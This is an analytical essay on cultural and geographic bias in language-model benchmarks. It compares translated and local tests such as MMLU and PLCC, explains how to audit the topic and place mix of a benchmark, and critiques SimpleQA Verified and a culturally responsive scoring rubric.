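A translated test could still be useful if it ranked models in the same order as a local one. Thellmann and colleagues examined this by comparing translated MMLU with seven sets of questions written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Two of the sets come from INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions in 44 languages. The column for pairs of models ranked in opposite order is calculated from tau and ignores ties.

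| Local test | Items | Tau | Pairs in opposite order | Top-five models in common | Evidence that translated MMLU adds information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university-entrance and professional exams | 545 | 0.89 | 5.5% | 5 | Strong |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 0.88 | 6.0% | 5 | Strong |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 534 | 0.87 | 6.5% | 5 | Strong |
| Norwegian public broadcaster's quizzes | 3,600 | 0.85 | 7.5% | 4 | Strong |
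| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 0.82 | 9.0% | 3 | Weak |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 224 | 0.72 | 14.0% | 3 | Weak |
| SwedishFacts | 1,292 | 0.51 | 24.5% | 3 | None clear |

The Danish tests and MMLU agree surprisingly well, since nearly all the Danish items require local knowledge and MMLU has hardly anything about Denmark. Large, capable models tend to beat small ones on both, so a high tau may show only that both tests separate strong models from weak ones.

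The last column comes from an analysis that allows for this. Thellmann and colleagues predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its score on Belebele, a reading test in the same language. They then added its score on translated MMLU to see whether the prediction improved. For the Swedish exams, translated MMLU explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models. For the Danish tests it explained only 0.9%, and the effect was no longer statistically significant if the researchers left out the Llama, Qwen or Cohere models.

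Translated MMLU did not significantly improve the predictions for SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events. SwedishFacts was also the only one of the seven tests without multiple-choice options, so the format may partly explain the result. A multiple-choice version of the same questions would help settle this.

Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test works best when it covers the same subjects as the local one. Their results support this, but a translated test can still be useful when the local one contains many local questions. The Norwegian quizzes contain many, and translated MMLU still predicted scores on them well. For someone choosing among the best models, the top five matter more than the whole ranking, and on three of the seven tests, two of the top five were different.

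Bias tests may also give different results when they are adapted from English. *JUBAKU* (2026) describes a hand-written Japanese test in which a model must choose between a biased and an unbiased option. Nine models chose the unbiased option 23% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did better on three Japanese versions of English-language tests. But the JUBAKU questions were designed to expose biased answers, which lowers scores whatever the culture, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the Japanese content.

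### Two models on three Polish tests

The clearest reversal between real models comes from Poland. On PLCC, the test by Dadas and colleagues, Bielik did much better than Alibaba's larger Qwen-2.5. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026), who developed Bielik, report both models' scores on two other Polish tests in *Bielik 11B v3*. The table uses the Bielik version that Dadas and colleagues tested.

| Test | What it contains | Qwen-2.5 72B | Bielik 11B v2.3 |
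|---|---|---|---|
| Open PL LLM Leaderboard | Mostly text classification and reading tasks | 67.92 | 65.71 |
| Polish Medical Leaderboard | Questions from Polish specialist medical exams | 63.89 | 43.26 |
| PLCC | Polish history, geography, culture, art and language | 39.17 | 62.17 |

Qwen is slightly ahead on the general language tasks, far ahead on medicine and far behind on PLCC. The medical questions come from real exams for Polish doctors, so translation cannot explain Qwen's lead on them. A question written in Poland may require little knowledge of Poland if its subject is much the same everywhere. The two models would tie on a test made up of about 53% medical questions and 47% PLCC questions. A Polish hospital could have good reason to choose Qwen, and a Polish tourist office could have good reason to choose the other model.

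Much of Bielik's score comes from its extra training on Polish text. Its developers built it by enlarging Mistral 7B, a French company's model that scored 21.83% on PLCC, about 40 points lower than Bielik.

The scores by category show how far Bielik's success depends on the mix within PLCC.

| Category | Qwen-2.5 72B | Llama-3.1 405B | Bielik 11B v2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and entertainment | 25 | 56 | 58 |
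| Culture and tradition | 30 | 57 | 61 |
| Geography | 45 | 74 | 68 |
| Grammar | 45 | 57 | 49 |
| History | 54 | 73 | 76 |
| Vocabulary | 36 | 43 | 61 |
| All questions | 39.17 | 60.00 | 62.17 |

Bielik leads Qwen in all six categories, so no mix of them could put Qwen ahead. Bielik's lead could range from 4 points on a test of grammar alone to 33 points on a test of art and entertainment alone.

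Bielik's lead over Meta's Llama, a model about 37 times its size, is less secure. It scores 18 points higher on vocabulary, which includes idioms, slang and regional expressions. Without that category, Llama would win by 63.4% to 62.4%. Matching such a large model is still impressive, but Bielik comes out ahead only because Dadas and colleagues made vocabulary one of six equally weighted categories. Equal weighting is reasonable, but so would be giving more weight to everyday customs than to grammar.

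The order of the two best models from the end of 2024 was even more sensitive to the choice of questions. Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 scored 83.00% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.67%, a difference of two questions. Claude scored ten percentage points higher on grammar. If PLCC had contained twice as many grammar questions, and each model had answered the added ones as accurately as the existing ones, Claude would have led by 82.1% to 81.0%.

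Scores on PLCC have risen a lot since then. Codesota's *PLCC*, a copy of the leaderboard from October 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 97% and GPT-5.4 at 92.2%. The Gemini model correctly answered every question about geography and about culture and tradition. The mix of categories affects scores much less when a model answers nearly every question correctly.

The choice of questions still matters for models that companies can run on their own computers. Ociepa and colleagues report a score of 71.83% for version 3 of Bielik, just above the 71.67% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Qwen3-32B, about three times the size of Bielik, scored 37.67%.

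### Comparison with users' preferences

Another way to judge a benchmark's choice of questions is to check whether its ranking of models agrees with the preferences of people who use them. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 30 models, using preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the results for Chinese, except for two tests of language understanding that also had low correlations.

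| Test in Chinese | Source of the questions | Correlation with users' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | School mathematics, translated from English | 0.855 |
| ARC | Science questions, machine-translated from English | 0.818 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exams | 0.682 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions about common misconceptions, machine-translated from English | 0.547 |
| Global MMLU | MMLU, translated by people | 0.487 |
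| MMLU | Machine-translated from English | 0.473 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that local benchmarks such as CMMLU are crucial because translations miss the language and culture that influence users' judgements. Comparing CMMLU with translated MMLU supports this, but the comparison covers only one local test in one language. With 30 models, the 95% range for a correlation of 0.68 runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.84, which includes the correlation for Global MMLU. The difference is somewhat more certain than that range suggests, because the same models were tested on both benchmarks.

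Scores on the translated mathematics and science tests correlated with users' judgments even better than CMMLU scores did. A test's subject therefore matters more here than whether the test is local. Translation quality seems to matter even less, since using human translators for MMLU raised the correlation by only 0.014.

Agreement with users' votes is also a poor measure of cultural knowledge. Wu and colleagues examined requests in six languages from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection, and found that 30–45% were for help with writing. Programming and commonsense reasoning were also common. A user's vote for the better of two cover letters gives little evidence of which model knows more Chinese history.

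Scores on local exams do not always match users' preferences, either. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) compared leading models' results with votes on the same site, now called LMArena. Scores on INCLUDE and on a translated mathematics competition both had a slight to moderate negative correlation with the votes. The paper attributes this to the tests measuring reasoning and factual recall rather than command of a language. How much the models differ in strength may also matter, because mathematics scores can separate strong models from weak ones, as in Wu and colleagues' study, without showing which of several strong models people prefer to talk to.

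### Why open questions point to Japan

Most of these tests name a subject and check what the model knows about it. An open question can instead show which countries a model brings up when many would be suitable. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models open questions about culture and found a strong inclination towards countries such as Japan across models, languages and topics. In a hypothetical case, a person asks for a traditional craft worth learning about, and the model suggests Japanese pottery when Peruvian weaving would have been just as good. The suggestion is valid, so a benchmark with an answer key would not detect the pattern, which appears only when researchers count the countries across many replies.

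By contrast, the models that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested favoured American answers to factual questions that named no country. A model may treat the United States as the normal setting for practical matters and Japan as a typical example of an interesting culture. If researchers used only one kind of question, their conclusion about which country the model favours would depend on which kind they chose.

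A model can mention Japan often without knowing it well. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) tests models on facts grouped by the language in which they originated. Of 108 questions based on Japanese knowledge, GPT-5 missed 79 and Qwen3-235B missed 101. These counts come from exact matching. A manual check confirmed most of the errors but found some correct answers among them. Models did better on facts from English articles and on facts from other languages that had spread into English, though the paper cautions that subjects without an English article may simply be more obscure. Even so, a benchmark of questions based on Japanese knowledge would suggest that models underrepresent Japan, while a set of open questions would suggest that they overrepresent it.

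## Counting topics, places and repeated questions

A benchmark can have too many questions about one country only in comparison with some other mix of questions. An audit states what that other mix is and measures how far the benchmark is from it. It has five steps:

1. Choose a reference distribution, meaning the share of items that each topic or place ought to have.
2. Label every item with its topic and place.
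3. Compare the benchmark's shares with the reference shares.
4. Look for clusters of questions that ask nearly the same thing.
5. Repair the set by deleting, reweighting or adding items, then count again.

Researchers should choose the reference before counting, because once they have seen the counts they can pick whichever reference makes their benchmark look balanced.

### Measuring the distance between two mixes

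Suppose that 60% of a benchmark's items concern North America, 30% Europe and 10% South America, while the reference shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. If q is the benchmark's share of a category and p is the reference share, the distance between the two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences:

distance = ½Σ|q − p| = ½(|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2

A distance of 0.2 means that a fifth of the items would have to change category for the two mixes to match. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, the makers would have to swap 200 North American items for South American ones. The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no category in common.

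The result depends on the categories. If the auditor combines North and South America, both mixes become 70% American and 30% European, and the distance falls to zero even though the questions are the same. With fine categories, chance alone can produce a sizable distance in a small benchmark. If researchers drew 100 items at random from fifty equally weighted countries, the average distance from the reference would be about 0.27, compared with about 0.04 for 5,000 items.

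The measure also reveals little about small places. Jamaica has about 0.03% of the world's people, so leaving it out hardly changes the distance from a population reference. An auditor should therefore also report how many places have no items.

### Choosing a reference

The table compares an invented English-language benchmark with four references. In the benchmark, 20% of the items are about the United States, 8% are about India and the rest are about other countries. The shares of population and first-language speakers are rough.

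| Reference | United States | India | Distance from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 4% | 18% | 0.16 |
| People whose first language is English | More than half | Under 1% | At least 0.30 |
| English web text about culture | 18.1% | 8.3% | 0.02 |
| Use of the chatbot Claude | 21.6% | 5.8% | 0.02 |

The web-text figures come from *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) and describe the English documents in a large web collection that had cultural content and a recognisable location. The figures for Claude come from two Anthropic publications, one on use around the world and a brief on India that covers November 2025.

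The benchmark has five times as many questions about the United States as it should based on population, and fewer than half as many as it should about India. It has too few about the United States based on first-language speakers, and is nearly balanced based on web text or use of Claude. The right reference depends on the purpose. Population suits a public body that wants to know whether a model could serve everyone, and speakers suit a test of a single language. Web text helps show whether a model has learned what was available to it. A company checking how well it serves its current customers would use their requests.

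Each kind of reference also has several versions. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technology of websites, found English on 49.7% of the sites whose language it had identified. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates that English accounts for 20.08% of web pages and Chinese for 19.04%, but it puts Chinese at only 2.77% among the most visited sites. A benchmark maker who promises to "match the web" could give Chinese almost as many items as English, or about an eighth as many.

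User requests have a more serious drawback, because they come disproportionately from richer countries. Anthropic found that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of working-age people, compared with 0.27 times for India and 0.2 times for Nigeria. If benchmark makers gave each country items in proportion to its use of Claude, Singapore would get 23 times as many per working-age person as Nigeria. Anthropic (2026) reports that income per person largely explains these differences. People who avoid a chatbot because it knows little about their country would also be missing from the reference. The figures are also based on where users live, and a user in Singapore may be asking about Nigeria.

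Records of the requests themselves avoid that last problem. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with questions people had asked chatbots. The benchmark questions were concentrated in one topic, while users' questions covered many, including the energy transition, which barely appeared in the benchmarks.

An earlier audit, *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021), found a similar contrast in the people, places and organisations named in four sets of English questions. In Natural Questions, which consists of searches typed into Google, 80% of the names were linked to a country where English is widely spoken. The share was 63% in SQuAD, whose annotators wrote questions about given texts, and lower in the other two sets. Natural Questions also left out the fewest countries, 49, compared with 93 for SQuAD.

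Faisal and colleagues call Natural Questions a model example of a representative dataset, which is reasonable if it is meant to represent people who use Google. They also note that all four datasets have very few names from Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. In every dataset, including Natural Questions, a country's total economic output predicted its share of names better than its population did. Faisal and colleagues declined to give a single score for representativeness because the right measure depends on what a dataset is for.

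### Labelling places

Comparing a benchmark with a reference requires deciding which place each item is about. Faisal and colleagues did this by matching names to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and looking up the associated countries. A person counted towards the countries of birth, death and citizenship, so a question about Albert Einstein counted towards both Germany and the United States. The method takes little work, but it misses places that a question implies without naming anyone or anything, as in "What do people eat on New Year's Eve?"

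Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *DLAMA*, used a similar method to count Western facts in older tests, in which models completed sentences such as "The capital of England is …". They looked at 26 kinds of fact involving a person or a place, and counted a fact as Western if it was linked to one of 21 countries in Western Europe, North America and Oceania. By this count, 63.6% of the facts in LAMA, the best-known of these tests, were Western, as were 62.7% of those in X-FACTR. Both tests drew on T-REx, a collection of facts that also appear in the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles. Most of their slant came from T-REx, where 57.1% of the facts were Western. LAMA also kept only answers that a model could produce as a single unit of text, which may have favoured Western names.

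Keleg and Magdy then built a more even test from Wikidata facts. For each kind of fact, they collected up to 1,000 about Arab countries and up to 1,000 about Western ones, and did the same for Asia and South America. On the multilingual version of LAMA, an English model answering in English beat an Arabic model answering in Arabic by 37.9% to 24.4%. On the Arab and Western facts in the new test, it led by only 29.6% to 27.7%. The tests differed in other ways too (for example, Keleg and Magdy favored subjects with long Wikipedia articles), so the more even mix may not explain the whole change. But the Arabic model did much better on Arab facts (33.6%) than on Western ones (23.0%), as one would expect if the mix mattered.

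Many items can't be clearly linked to a place. For *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) searched computational linguistics papers and recorded 13,462 datasets. They found explicit evidence of which country the data represented for only 18.2% of the datasets. Five countries accounted for 36.4% of the links between datasets and countries, and 39 of 197 countries had none. Language was a poor guide to country, since a dataset labelled "Spanish" may represent Spain but not Peru.

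English appeared in 70.7% of the datasets without a country label and in 49.9% of those with one, so the labels were not missing at random. An audit that drops unlabelled items may therefore drop many that assume an American or British setting without saying so, and make a benchmark look more international than it is. It is safer to count "no country stated" as a separate category and have people read a sample of those items.

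### Tagging culture automatically

People can label a few thousand items by hand, as Singh and colleagues' annotators did for MMLU, but not millions. Sahu and colleagues used a language model, Cohere's Command A, to tag 5.6 million pieces of text from ten datasets, most of which were made for training models. The model tagged each text's subject, task and place, and which of AlKhamissi and colleagues' four senses of culture it involved, if any. It could also apply the label "general culture" to looser references.

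The tagger found cultural content in 65.0% of the web documents, 23.9% of users' conversations with chatbots and 0.8% of a set of reasoning exercises. These shares depend heavily on how cultural content is defined. The tagger's "general culture" category includes translation, and it gave 94.6% of translation tasks a cultural tag. For example, it assigned Brazil to a request to translate a line about a knight's final battle into Brazilian Portuguese. A model could translate that line well without knowing anything about Brazil beyond its language.

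Sahu and colleagues checked the tags against three human annotators in each of seven language groups, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The annotators mostly agreed about places (0.47 to 0.94) but much less about the type of culture (0.24 to 0.57). Agreement between the tagger and the majority of annotators ranged from 0.49 to 1.00 for places and from 0.11, for texts in traditional Chinese, to 0.61 for culture. Sahu and colleagues argue that the tags are reliable enough for large trends. That seems right for comparing web text with reasoning exercises, where the difference is very large. For a benchmark of 500 items, the place tags would be a useful starting point, but people would need to check the culture tags one by one.

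A list of categories can reveal only the gaps that its compilers thought to name. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) instead used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, then looked for pairs of concepts that rarely occurred together in a benchmark. In MMLU, the concept of historical events almost never occurred with that of the Middle East, and Cuba almost never occurred with military conflict. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that the test has no question about the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis. The method needs no list of topics, but it can find gaps only among concepts that the model already represents, so it would miss a custom absent from the model's training data.

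### An audit of 277 cultural benchmarks

Researchers can also audit many benchmarks to find subjects that none of them covers. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, examined 277 benchmarks and other test sets about culture. They sorted each into one or more of 14 categories, such as knowledge, dialects, and norms and morals, and recorded the regions it covered. The 14 categories and 19 regions gave 266 combinations.

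For comparison, they used web text from a collection of 30.9 billion documents. They assigned documents to regions by web address and used software to sort them by topic into the 14 categories. All 266 combinations of region and topic had at least 50 web documents, but 56 (21%) had no benchmark.

The gaps were concentrated in a few regions. Benchmarks were missing for 11 of the 14 categories in the Caribbean, 10 in Central America, 7 in Central Asia and 6 in Middle Africa. Of the gaps, 18 concerned values, and another 20 concerned social context and people's goals when they communicate. Knowledge and physical objects had better coverage, probably because it is easier to write a question about a dish than about when a polite refusal is sincere.

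Two of the researchers labelled the benchmarks, and their agreement on the categories was low, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.43. This measure divides the number of labels that both people chose by the number that either chose. If one person labels a benchmark "norms" and "values" and the other labels it "norms" and "dialects", the overlap is one label out of three, or 0.33. The researchers resolved their disagreements through discussion, which may have made the final labels more reliable, but another pair could well have chosen different ones.

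Agreement was lower still for web topics. Two people sorted 100 topics into the categories, agreeing with a kappa of 0.25, and could not settle on a category for 15 of them even after discussion. The automatic label matched theirs for 22.4% of the other 85.

To see whether such errors mattered, Al Ghussin and colleagues changed the web labels at random, at about the observed error rate, and repeated the count 1,000 times. Every combination still had enough web text each time. But this test was easy to pass, because random changes scatter documents across all the categories and are unlikely to leave one empty. The test also did not change the benchmark labels, which determine where the 56 gaps are.

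The regional pattern is more reliable than any single gap, because the researchers could usually take a benchmark's regions from its documentation. Readers can reasonably conclude that the Caribbean has few cultural benchmarks, but not that it lacks exactly 11 kinds. The true gaps may be larger than those counted, because labels apply to whole benchmarks. A benchmark that covers food and values in thirty countries counts toward both categories in every region it includes, even if all its questions about the Caribbean are about food.

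The reference was also sensitive to sampling. Earlier versions of the study used a reduced sample of English web text and found neither web text nor benchmarks for whole regions, including the Caribbean. With the full collection, the number of English documents linked to the Caribbean rose from 1.4 million to 66.5 million, and the apparent shortage of web text disappeared. A large number of documents does not guarantee variety. When the study divided the text more finely by language and region, over half the sampled documents in 34% of the groups came from a single website.

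### When counts of countries mislead

A benchmark can have the right number of items for every country and still test very little knowledge of some of them. Keleg and Magdy's test includes questions about the official language of 22 Arab countries. These questions cover the countries evenly, but the answer is always "Arabic", so a model that gives that answer every time would score 100% on them.

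Keleg and Magdy measure the variety of answers by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of items with a given answer. The entropy, H, is 0 when every answer is the same, and 2 to the power H is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. For the capitals of the 22 Arab countries, H is 4.5, equivalent to 22 different answers. For the test's 1,000 items on the native languages of people from Arab countries, H is only 1.0, equivalent to two. Older tests had the same fault. In the multilingual version of LAMA, "French" was the correct answer to 60% of the questions about a person's native language.

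The entropy of the answers doesn't catch every kind of repetition. SimpleQA's questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded have many different answers but test one narrow kind of knowledge. Auditors therefore also need to compare the questions themselves. They could group the questions by country and count how many kinds of knowledge each group tests.

### How Google reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions

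SimpleQA Verified is the most fully documented attempt to find and remove such repetition. Haas and colleagues did the work themselves, and reported how many questions remained after each stage and the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
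| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect website owners' limits on AI use | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance kinds of answer and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Check sources, answers other than numbers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Check sources, numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
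| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The rule of one question per source page stops a writer from taking ten questions from one article, but not from asking the same question about ten towns that each have their own article.

To find those, the researchers used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Questions with similar meanings have lists that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

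similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 when two lists, a and b, point the same way. The researchers removed 224 questions as too alike, using a similarity above 0.77 as the threshold. They report that this threshold worked well, but not how many distinct questions it removed or how many repeats it missed. The threshold applies only to the embedding model they used, because another model would give the same two questions a different similarity.

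They then compared the questions' words, giving more weight to words that are rare across the set, and manually reviewed every pair with a similarity above 0.4. They removed another 207 questions this way. The repeats included the questions about Indian transport offices and *South Park* episodes, which share unusual words, though each is about a different office or scene.

The next stage removed 809 questions because the owners of the source websites had restricted how AI companies could use their pages. If news sites restrict such use more often than encyclopedias do, removing them would also have changed the mix of topics, but Haas and colleagues do not report whether it did.

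They balanced the remaining questions first by type of answer, because dates alone made up almost a third of SimpleQA, and then by topic. They aimed for a more even spread rather than one that matched a record of what people ask. They did not balance the questions by country.

Finally, the researchers checked each answer in the answer key against its sources and against the replies of models that could search the web, and removed questions whose sources conflicted. They also set a range of accepted values for numerical answers. The original answer to a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 was 8,282, and the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

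### Why Gemini's steady score says little about bias

Removing 1,662 repetitive questions, 38% of the set, lowered Gemini's score only from 55.1% to 54.4%. Accepting a range of numbers, without removing any questions, changed the score by 1.9 points. The small drop after removing the repetitive questions does not show that the repetition was harmless.

The score shows only that Gemini found the removed questions about as hard as the rest. Its score on the removed questions must have been about 56%, based on the figures in the table. If a model scores 55% on questions about Colombian founding dates and 55% on everything else, the share of founding-date questions doesn't affect its overall score, even though it determines what that score represents.

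The way Haas and colleagues chose which questions to keep also hides the effect. From each group of questions with the same source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, and they applied a similar preference in later cuts. Keeping the hardest questions from each group would have lowered the score. If the repetitive questions were unusually hard, removing them would have raised it, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

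The stage-by-stage scores also cover only one model. Haas and colleagues compared 13 models on the original and finished sets. The average score hardly changed, but three models did significantly worse on the finished set: GPT-4o by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.4. Only OpenAI's o4-mini did significantly better, by 2.9 points. DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4.

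GPT-4o was one of the three models used to select hard questions, and the two Claude models are successors to another of the three. Phang and colleagues found that such selection lowers scores most for models related to the one used to select, so the changes probably reflect the selection more than the new mix of topics. A cleaner test would keep one random question from each cluster, score many models, and compare the results with those from deleting the same number of questions at random from the whole set.

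*Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) tested many more models, 66 in all, on four benchmarks. Its method links every pair of questions that are too similar, then looks for the largest set of questions with no linked pair. In about 16% of the configurations tried, the ranking of models on the reduced set differed noticeably from the full ranking (a correlation below 0.95). Most of those configurations used strict thresholds, which left few questions. According to the paper, such a difference means either that the reduced set corrected poor coverage or that the method failed. To tell which, researchers would need a reference for what the benchmark ought to cover.

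### Repairing the mix

Deleting repeated questions can move a benchmark further from the reference it is compared with. Zahra and colleagues count 8.4% of SimpleQA's questions as referring to the Global South. If an editor deleted all but one of the questions about Colombian founding dates, that share would fall to 5.8%. Most of the world's people live in the Global South, so the benchmark would move further from a reference based on population, even though the deleted questions added little breadth.

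Evaluators can also keep the repeated questions and widen the margin of error with Miller's correction for clusters. But this doesn't change the score, so the repeated questions keep their full weight.

Suppose the invented benchmark has 60 North American, 30 European and 10 South American items, and the target split is 40%, 30% and 30%. The makers have three main options.

| Repair | Items in the new set | Approximate equivalent in equally weighted items |
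|---|---|---|
| Delete items until the shares match | 33 | 33 |
| Keep all items and change their weights | 100 | 68 |
| Replace 20 North American items with new South American ones | 100 | 100 |

Deleting items is wasteful because the ten South American items limit how large the remaining set can be. With weighting, each item counts p/q times as much, so a North American item counts two-thirds as much and a South American item three times as much. The equivalent number of items is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 100² / 146.7, or about 68.

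Weighting also magnifies mistakes. If the answer key is wrong on one South American item, a model that answers correctly would lose three points instead of one. If a single person from Buenos Aires wrote all ten items, 30% of the score would depend on what that person thought to ask about the continent. Of the three repairs, only replacing items adds knowledge the benchmark lacked, and it requires people who have that knowledge to write the new questions.

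## Scoring questions for the knowledge they leave out

A benchmark can match its reference distribution for every country and still accept only facts that somebody has written down. A count by country treats a question about Colombia the same whether it asks for an official founding date or for how farmers there predict rain. Besides counting places, Zahra and colleagues therefore scored SimpleQA's questions for the kind of knowledge they accept. Their method comes from culturally responsive evaluation, which researchers developed to judge schools and public programmes.

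### Culturally responsive evaluation

Programme evaluators judge whether services such as reading schemes or health services work. Frierson, Hood and Hughes, in *A Guide to Conducting Culturally Responsive Evaluations*, call an evaluation culturally responsive if it "fully takes into account the culture of the program". Hood, Hopson and Kirkhart (2015), in *Culturally Responsive Evaluation*, trace the idea to Reid E. Jackson, who studied segregated schools for African Americans in Kentucky, Florida and Alabama in the 1930s and 1940s. Stafford Hood first used the name in 1998. Evaluators have since developed many versions of the approach, according to *Cultural responsiveness in evaluation*.

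Evaluators in this tradition learn a community's history before they design an evaluation, involve the people affected, and adapt their tests to the setting. If they were judging a reading scheme in a place where families value retelling stories aloud, a written test would miss that skill, and giving the same test to more children from these families would not help. Hood and colleagues similarly warn against token representation and ask evaluators to consider what they will accept as evidence.

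Zahra and colleagues apply this reasoning to benchmarks. One SimpleQA question asks for the year the Colombian municipality of Sonsón was founded. The official date is easy to mark, but the question leaves out the history of the people who lived there before the municipality existed. A benchmark could add similar questions about municipalities in fifty more countries and still leave out that kind of history.

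### The six-part rubric

Zahra and colleagues score each question from 0 to 2 on six parts. The total is the question's "deficit", which runs from 0 (best) to 12 (worst).

| Part | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western reference | None | Implied | Question makes sense only in a Western framework |
| Source accessibility | Sources in several language traditions | Mainly English sources, but others exist | Only English archives can answer |
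| Single truth | Allows for variation | Implies one answer | Demands exactly one answer |
| Individual focus | Acknowledges collective action | Puts an individual in the foreground | Treats an individual as the only actor |
| Global South | Knowledge on its own terms | Seen through a Western or colonial lens | Absent, or presented as a colonial grant |
| Oral knowledge | Oral tradition could answer | Written sources lead, oral ones support | Only written archives can answer |

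One SimpleQA question asks what year Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry, who also served as Pakistan's president, was elected Speaker of the country's National Assembly. Zahra and colleagues give the question a total score of 7. The next table shows how a lenient reader and a strict one might apply the rubric to it.

| Part | Lenient | Strict | Reason for the score or the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western reference | 0 | 1 | The assembly is Pakistani but follows a British model |
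| Source accessibility | 0 | 1 | Urdu sources probably exist, but English ones may be easier to find |
| Single truth | 2 | 2 | The question demands one year |
| Individual focus | 1 | 1 | It names one man, although the members elected him |
| Global South | 0 | 1 | It concerns Pakistan's own politics, but an office with colonial origins |
| Oral knowledge | 1 | 2 | People may remember the election but not the exact year |
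| Total | 4 | 8 | |

Both readings are defensible, yet one total is twice the other. The published score of 7 is the highest that any SimpleQA question received, and only eight questions received it. By this score, a question about Pakistani politics is among the worst in the set, and deleting it would improve the benchmark's average even though SimpleQA rarely covers that subject.

### What the scores were

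Automated rules scored all 4,326 questions. The mean deficit was 1.78 out of 12, and 54.8% scored 1, the lowest total of any question. Only 7.1% scored 4 or more. To test the rubric, two people independently scored 52 questions and then discussed their disagreements. The last column gives their agreement after that discussion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Part | Mean deficit | Questions scoring above 0 | Agreement between the two people |
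|---|---|---|---|
| Western reference | 0.15 | 13.9% | 0.44 |
| Source accessibility | 1.00 | 100% | 0.57 |
| Single truth | 0.29 | 24.0% | 0.94 |
| Individual focus | 0.07 | 6.7% | −0.24 |
| Global South | 0.08 | 7.9% | −0.40 |
| Oral knowledge | 0.18 | 12.9% | 0.76 |

Questions that ask for a date had a mean deficit of 2.30, compared with 1.69 for numbers, 1.61 for people and 1.37 for places. The type of answer accounted for 12.2% of the variation in scores, and the topic for 3.4%. Zahra and colleagues argue that asking for a date imposes one way of recording time on communities that use others. The Ethiopian calendar, for example, runs seven or eight years behind the Gregorian one, so a model that gave the correct Ethiopian year would probably be marked wrong.

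The higher score for dates may also come from the automated rules. Nearly every question that scored points for excluding oral knowledge also did so for requiring a single truth. Zahra and colleagues attribute this overlap to SimpleQA's design, but rules based on phrases such as "in what year" would produce the same pattern.

### Why the scores are unreliable

The automated rules did not follow the printed rubric. OpenAI required every SimpleQA question to have one indisputable answer, so every question should score 2 for single truth, but 76% scored 0. The rubric also gives 2 points when the Global South is absent. Nearly 92% of the questions do not refer to it, yet none scored 2 on that part. Following the rubric on these two parts alone would raise the mean deficit from 1.78 to at least 5.2. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that their rules were conservative and that careful scoring by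 hand might produce a higher mean.

Every question scored exactly 1 on source accessibility, so this component supplies more than half of the mean. It cannot distinguish one question from another, and Zahra and colleagues left it out of their statistical model of the scores. A score of 1 also means that sources in other languages exist, which contradicts their statement that every question requires checking in English-language archives. The two people who scored the 52 questions evidently did not give them all a 1, because their alpha was 0.57 and alpha is undefined when every score is the same.

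Even after discussing their differences, the raters had negative agreement scores on individual focus and on the Global South, which means that they agreed less often than chance would predict. If they used only 0 and 1 for the Global South part, they must have disagreed on more than half of the questions to get an alpha of −0.40. The 52 questions are only 1.2% of SimpleQA, although Zahra and colleagues describe them in one place as a 10% subsample.

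High agreement on the other parts would show that people apply the rubric consistently, not that the automated scores were right. The model GPT-5.6 Terra also scored the 52 questions, and its scores matched the automated ones on only 25.0% of questions for oral knowledge and 36.5% for Western reference. They matched on 98.1% for source accessibility, but the model could reach that figure by giving nearly every question a 1.

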